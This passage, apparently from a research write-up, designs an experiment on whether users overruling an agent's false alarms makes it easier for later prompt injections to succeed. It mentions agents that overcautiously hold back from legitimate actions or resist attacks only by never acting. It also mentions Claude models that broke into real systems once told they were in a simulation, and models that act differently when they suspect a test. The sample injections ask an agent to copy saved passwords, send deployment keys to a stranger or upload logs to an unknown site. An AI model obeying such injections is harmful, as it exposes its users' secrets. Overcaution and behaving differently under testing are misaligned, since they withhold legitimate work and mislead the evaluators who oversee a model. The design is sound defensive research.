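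Drift should also be larger in models that recognize attacks by their wording, which Ye and colleagues suspect is how most current defences work. Such a model would treat the programmer's overrides as evidence that phrases like "ignore the warnings below" are harmless in this project, and it may have little other evidence to use. A model that judges text by its source might learn to flag brisk notes less often without becoming more likely to follow instructions in them.

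Some models may instead become more cautious as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists "caution that builds up" among the topics specific to that model. An experiment should therefore allow for a change in either direction.

### Why near-zero rates could hide drift

When attacks almost never succeed, a real loss of resistance can be hard to notice. The table applies the earlier bell-curve model to the Trajectory Labs figures for tests without safeguards and shows what would happen if overrides raised the agent's threshold. The shifts, in standard deviations, are roughly those found earlier for ten harmless texts (0.2) and for one transcript in Claude Opus 4.8 (1.2).

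| Starting success rate | After a shift of 0.2 | After a shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.17% | 2.7% |
| 19.03% | 25% | 63% |

In 720 attempts, the smaller shift would add about 42 successful attacks against the more vulnerable model, but fewer than one against the more resistant model. A tester would almost certainly miss the change in the more resistant model, even though its attack success rate had nearly doubled. The exact numbers depend on the bell curve, which may describe such rare events poorly.

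Averaging over many kinds of attack would hide the change further. If only 5 of the 72 scenarios resembled the notes the user had approved, and the attack success rate in those five rose from 0% to 20%, the overall rate would rise by just 1.4 percentage points.

A low rate also covers only the attacks that someone has tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, says that 6,000 failed attempts in another test don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's original emails succeeded less than 1% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, but that agent was still vulnerable, since a forged quote was often enough to make it send the reply.

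## How an evaluation could measure the drift

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a user rightly overrules an agent's alarms and a real injection follows in the same conversation. The closest experiments each lack part of this. Liang and colleagues had users waive checks, but the serious tasks came in a fresh session and involved no attacker. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts a harmless conversation before each real injection, but the user never overrules the agent during that conversation. Xu and colleagues planted injections in long everyday conversations, but they scored what the agent wrote in its memory files rather than whether it resisted a later attack.

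Researchers could build the missing experiment mostly from existing tools. They would run an agent many times through a session like the programmer's morning, varying what she says about its warnings. At the end of each run, they would show it one more note, either harmless or an attack.

### Six histories

Every conversation except the control with no history starts with 30 episodes. In each episode, the agent opens a note while working on a task, responds to the note and gets a short reply from the user.

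| History | What happens in an episode | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing comes before the test | Effects of a long conversation |
| Matched | The agent handles an ordinary note and the user says "Thanks, carry on" | Serves as the baseline |
| Overruled | The agent flags a harmless note and the user says "This is fine, go ahead" | Serves as the main test |
| Confirmed | The agent flags a real injection and the user says "Good catch, skip it" | Habituation to alarms of any kind |
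| Unrelated corrections | The user corrects the agent's formatting | General deference after any correction |
| Overruled with reason and scope | The user says "Ana wrote this and I asked her to. That covers this file only" | Overgeneralization caused by vague wording |

The main comparison is between the overruled and matched histories. Both have the same tasks, length and number of user messages, so conversation length can't explain a difference between them. Even short histories need this control, because the share of safe replies began to fall around the third or fourth turn in the adversarial conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran.

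If resistance falls as far after the user corrects formatting as after the user overrules alarms, the agent has become more deferential in general, and overruling its alarms has no special effect. If resistance also falls after the user confirms true alarms, habituation is the likely cause, since the agent should become more careful after learning from confirmed attacks. Comparing the overruled and confirmed histories would exaggerate the effect of overrides, because the difference would include this added caution.

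In one conversation history, the user gives a reason and scope for each correction. If resistance falls after "This is fine" but not after these longer replies, users could protect themselves by including both when they correct the model.

Researchers can vary the number of overrides by putting 0, 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them among the 30 episodes and making the rest ordinary, which keeps the length constant. The last override should always come in the final episode, because recent examples can matter more than old ones.

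A separate factor is the gap between the last override and the test, which could be 0, 5 or 20 further ordinary episodes. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, give a rough idea of how quickly an effect might fade. They asked three open models a series of questions and recorded which ones the models refused. On one dataset, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal 67% of the time. If only the previous reply matters, the influence of a refusal shrinks with each turn by a factor of

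0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57.

If 57% of the effect carried over from each turn to the next, about 6% (0.57⁵) would remain after five turns. But consecutive questions were similar, so some of the persistence probably came from the questions rather than the earlier replies. An override also stays in the context, so its effect could last much longer. Simhi and colleagues found less carry-over when the topic kept changing, so the episodes in the gap should stay on the same project.

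### Probes in pairs

Each conversation ends with a probe, a new tool result that contains an instruction. Half of the probes are real injections, and each is paired with a harmless one that has almost the same wording. The pairs vary in how much they differ from what the user approved when she overruled earlier alarms, for example about comments in a configuration file.

| Distance from the overrides | Harmless lookalike | Real injection |
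|---|---|---|
| Same source | A comment in the file asks for the project's test script to be run | A comment in the file asks for a script that copies saved passwords |
| Another source | An email asks for the test script | An email asks for the password-copying script |
| Another kind of text | A bug report asks for a log to be attached to the ticket | A bug report asks for a log to be uploaded to an unknown site |
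| Higher stakes | An email asks for a new key to be stored in the company's vault | An email asks for the deployment keys to be sent to a stranger |

If the agent becomes less resistant only to instructions from the same source, it may have learned to trust that file. If it also becomes less resistant to instructions in emails or other kinds of text, or to high-stakes requests, that would show it has overgeneralized.

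The wording should stay fixed when the source changes, because the source alone can have a large effect. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps. During a calendar task, the agents granted 26 of 32 permission requests that appeared to come from the calendar, but none when the same requests appeared to come from a music app.

The two texts in a pair must also differ in something the agent can observe, such as the contents of the script or the recipient's address. Otherwise no agent could treat them differently, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved. People who have only the agent's information should try to sort the pairs first, and researchers should drop any pair those people can't sort.

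AgentDojo could supply most of the setting. It simulates a bank, an office workspace, the chat service Slack and a travel agency (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*). Each environment has its own tools, user tasks such as paying a bill, and attacker tasks such as sending money to a given account. A run consists of a user task, either alone or with an attacker task hidden in a file or email.

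Kale and Vishwanath trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to recognize injections, and found that a classifier can score well on the usual test without detecting the injection itself. A simple formula based on only seven numbers about position in the conversation and text length separated attacks from other moments with a score of 0.91 to 0.98, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. When they compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection, the formula's score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. A test of overrides should therefore place attacks and lookalikes at the same point in the conversation and make them the same length.

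AgentDojo would need some changes:

- Each run has a single user task, so researchers would have to string tasks together and write the user's replies.
- It has few harmless instructions that an agent ought to follow, which the lookalikes require. Li and Wen's AgentDyn tasks could provide some.
- It reuses one attacker account in each application. An agent that had flagged that account in the confirmed history could recognize it in the probe, so every scenario needs a new one.

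### What to count

For each probe, researchers should record whether the agent carried out the instruction, warned the user and finished the user's task. In the main analysis, they should count the agent as having stopped whenever it didn't carry out the instruction, whatever the reason. Stopping at an attack is a hit, and stopping at a lookalike is a false alarm. The attack success rate is therefore 100% minus the hit rate.

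Counting only open refusals would miss most of the resistance. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, no model openly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs, although most attacks failed. An evaluation should still analyze warnings separately.

An agent can also look resistant because it never read the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) placed attacks at different points in short tasks. Against GPT-4o-mini, 60% of attacks succeeded when placed in the first tool result, and none succeeded in the fourth or fifth. But in 35 of the 40 runs with those later positions, the agent finished before reaching the attack. Researchers can avoid this by ending the recorded history with the tool result that contains the probe, so the agent's next reply always comes after it.

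Lookalikes also expose an agent that resists attacks only because it does nothing. *Your prompt injection defense metric might be lying to you*, a forum post, describes training several small models to resist injections. One of them, Mistral-Nemo, seemed to improve by 82 percentage points. But on 89 harmless prompts, it used a tool only once after training, compared with 65 times before.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exceed their permissions when nobody attacks them. Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its permissions in only 2.9% of runs, the lowest rate among 13 models, but it completed only 26.9% of its tasks. If each probe pairs an attack with a harmless lookalike, an agent that never acts will stop at both, so its results would not show any ability to tell them apart.

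### An invented set of results

Suppose an agent gets ten overrides before the probe. The figures in this table are invented. The cutoff is the agent's threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless text.

| History and result | Hits | False alarms | Attack success | d-prime | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 96% | 40% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Overruled, result A | 94% | 30% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.52 |
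| Overruled, result B | 80% | 38% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.31 |
| Overruled, result C | 80% | 12% | 20% | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Overruled, result D | 96% | 60% | 4% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

In result A, the agent's threshold rose by 0.27, but the agent distinguishes attacks from harmless notes as well as before. In the earlier calculation, ten harmless texts justified a rise of about 0.2, and ten harmless texts that the agent had flagged justified a rise of almost 0.4. The rise in result A is between these two figures, so it could be a reasonable response to the overrides, even though the attack success rate rose by half.

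In result B, the agent has become worse at telling attacks from harmless notes. It stops at nearly as many harmless notes as before, but five times as many attacks succeed. This change would not be justified however many harmless texts the agent reads.

Attack success is also 20% in result C, but only because the agent has become much too lax. A reminder to be careful might restore its old threshold, whereas in result B it would mostly add false alarms. In result D, attack success is the same as with the matched history, but the agent has become worse at telling attacks from harmless notes and stops at 50% more of the harmless ones. Someone who measured only attack success would treat B and C as the same problem and miss D.

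Researchers should decide beforehand how small a change in d-prime must be to count as no change. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges building damage, set this tolerance at 0.10. Result A would meet it, since the unrounded change is 0.075. But with 380 scenarios of each kind per history, the 95% margin of error on that change is about ±0.36, so the data would also be consistent with a real loss of discrimination. Reducing the margin to ±0.10 would take about 4,800 scenarios of each kind per history.

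D-prime is even less stable when attacks almost never succeed. A hit rate of 100% would make it infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of cases. With this correction, one successful attack in 380 instead of none lowers d-prime by 0.35.

The formulas also assume that attack scores and harmless scores are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that drops this assumption. Suppose attack scores average 2 and have 1.5 times the standard deviation of harmless scores. Moving the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.75 would then raise the calculated d-prime from 1.42 to 1.58, even though only the cutoff had changed. To check for this, researchers can ask the agent to rate its suspicion on a scale, which lets them estimate hits and false alarms at several cutoffs. They should ask in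 a copy of the conversation, since the question could make the agent more suspicious.

### How many scenarios

Let p₁ be the attack success rate after the matched history and p₂ the rate after the overrides. The number of independent scenarios needed for each history is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 2% to 6%, the formula gives 373 runs, so 380 allows for a few failed runs. The same formula works for false alarms.

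| Change to detect | Scenarios per history |
|---|---|
| Attack success from 4% to 20% (result B) | 61 |
| False alarms from 40% to 30% (result A) | 353 |
| Attack success from 2% to 6% | 373 |
| Attack success from 4% to 6% (result A) | 1,860 |
| Attack success from 0.09% to 0.17% | about 32,000 |

In result A, detecting a moved threshold from the fall in false alarms on lookalikes takes about a fifth as many scenarios as detecting it from the rise in attack success. The last row shows the small shift calculated earlier for the most resistant models. Nguyen and colleagues measured average attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%, so researchers could start with more vulnerable models. For the most resistant models, they would need to rely more on false alarms and on attacks that are harder to recognize.

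The sample must be larger if scenarios are related. If researchers write m variants of each basic scenario and results within each group of variants correlate at ρ, they must multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.2, a sample of 380 increases to about 1,060. Liu and colleagues accounted for related items by resampling whole groups of questions and examples to calculate their margins of error.

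Using the same scenarios after both histories usually makes the comparison more precise. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures such paired changes with

log[(a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)].

Here a is the number of attacks that succeed only after the overrides, and b is the number that succeed only after the matched history. If a is 19 and b is 4, the result is 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.49. The whole interval is above zero, so the overrides made a difference. This measure doesn't assume normal distributions.

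The main comparison needs 1,520 runs per model, with 380 attacks and 380 lookalikes after each of two histories. Testing every history, number of overrides and gap would take about 39,500 runs per model. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 per model, so even the full test is feasible. Both totals spread the 380 pairs over all four distances, so measuring the drift separately at each distance would take four times as many runs. Researchers should start with the main comparison and specify it in advance, because a few of the many possible comparisons will look significant by chance.

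### Turns the model would not have written

The easiest way to create a conversation history is to write the agent's alarms for it, but a model may react differently to words it would never have used. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use tools in conversation, warns that fixed earlier turns can act as examples and make later answers look better than they would in real use. *TurnWise* (2026) had one strong model write all the earlier assistant turns. This makes models easier to compare, but most of them are continuing a conversation they didn't write.

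Recording each model's own sessions and replaying them with small edits would be better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They kept the user's messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate its last reply. On a subset of 264 conversations, this raised average performance by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of the original replies, the gain was 0.068, so the shorter history didn't explain the improvement. They also replayed some conversations unedited, because a rerun alone can change the outcome.

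Replays could also show which part of an override weakens the agent's resistance. One version would remove the user's "This is fine, go ahead", and another would remove the agent's statement that it was carrying on. If resistance recovers only in the first version, the agent was responding to the user's approval, and if it recovers only in the second, the agent was continuing its own pattern. A replay can't show how the user would have reacted to the edited turns, but this matters little because her replies are so short.

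Long histories create a further problem if the agent's software summarizes them, because a summary may contain a false approval. In Chu's tests, agents given the full history instead of such a summary took no unauthorized actions in 120 runs. Researchers should turn summarizing off for the main test and clear any approvals the software has stored.

### Alarms that have to be provoked

A history with 30 overrides needs 30 false alarms, and a good agent may not raise that many. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that false warnings in untrusted text can make agents hold back from legitimate actions, and that system prompts urging caution can make this worse. A system prompt urging caution would produce plenty of alarms, but it would also change how the agent treats the probe. Researchers should instead try many harmless notes on the model and keep those it usually flags.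 They should use the same system prompt in every history and have someone check that the notes are harmless.

Overrides can also leave fewer alarms to override, because they can make the agent flag fewer harmless notes. If the agent flags 40% of harmless notes, it takes about 75 notes to get 30 false alarms. If overrides lower that rate to 30%, it takes about 100. An agent that learns quickly might never raise 30 false alarms.

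The experiment needs two versions. In one, the agent works through a fixed series of notes, the user overrules any false alarms, and researchers count the overrides. This shows what would happen in real use, but agents that raise more alarms also get more overrides. In the other, researchers fix the number of overrides by inserting alarms that the same model raised in separate sessions. The inserted turns are slightly artificial, but the number of overrides no longer depends on the agent's behavior. If both versions give the same result, neither the artificial turns nor the varying number of overrides is likely to explain it.

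### Models that notice the test

Thirty false alarms in one morning would be odd enough that a model might conclude it is being tested. It might then become more careful, or less careful, like the Claude models that broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Either reaction could hide or imitate the effect of overrides, especially if the overruled history looks more artificial than the matched one.

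The best way to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested is to make the sessions realistic, with notes adapted from real projects and ordinary work between the alarms. Researchers can then search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare how often they occur after each history. They should report results both with and without the runs that contain such remarks, because the overrides themselves may have made the model suspicious, and deleting those runs could bias the comparison. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so a few realistic histories with one or two overrides would be a useful check.

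### Errors in scoring

A second language model often decides whether an attack succeeded, and its errors can be as large as the effect researchers are looking for. When Nguyen and colleagues scored the same runs with a model and with fixed rules that checked what the agent had done, the average attack success rate was 19.6% with the model and 15.4% with the rules.

Random mistakes also make a real difference look smaller. When Liu and colleagues compared their judge model with human raters, it flagged 85.1% of the bad replies and passed 98.9% of the good ones. If a judge of attack success were equally accurate, true rates of 2% and 6% would appear as 2.8% and 6.1%. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 590 scenarios per history instead of 373.

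Responses should be scored by fixed rules wherever possible, for example by checking whether the agent sent anything to the attacker's address. If a judge is needed, it should be given the probe and the agent's response without the history, because thirty statements that the alarms were false might sway the judge as well as the agent. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave their judge only the model's output and had it score that output three times under differently worded instructions, with other judges settling unclear cases. People should also check a sample from each history without knowing which history it came from, since a judge that makes more errors on responses from one history could create a false difference between them.

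### Attacks that never change

Fixed attacks are good for comparing histories because everything else stays the same, but they underestimate what a determined attacker could do, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's revised emails showed. If every fixed attack fails after both histories, the test can't show whether overrides matter.

After the fixed attacks, researchers should let a model revise its attacks, with the same number of attempts against each history. If it practised only on the history with overrides, its attacks would suit that history best and the overrides would look more harmful than they are. Researchers should then test the final attacks on new scenarios. Revising the attacks also reduces the number of scenarios needed, because higher success rates are easier to compare. About 160 scenarios per history are enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45%.

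The evaluation should also vary how much information the attacking model gets. In the more realistic version, it would be told only that users sometimes overrule alarms. In a harsher version, it would be given the whole conversation and could imitate the notes that the user approved.
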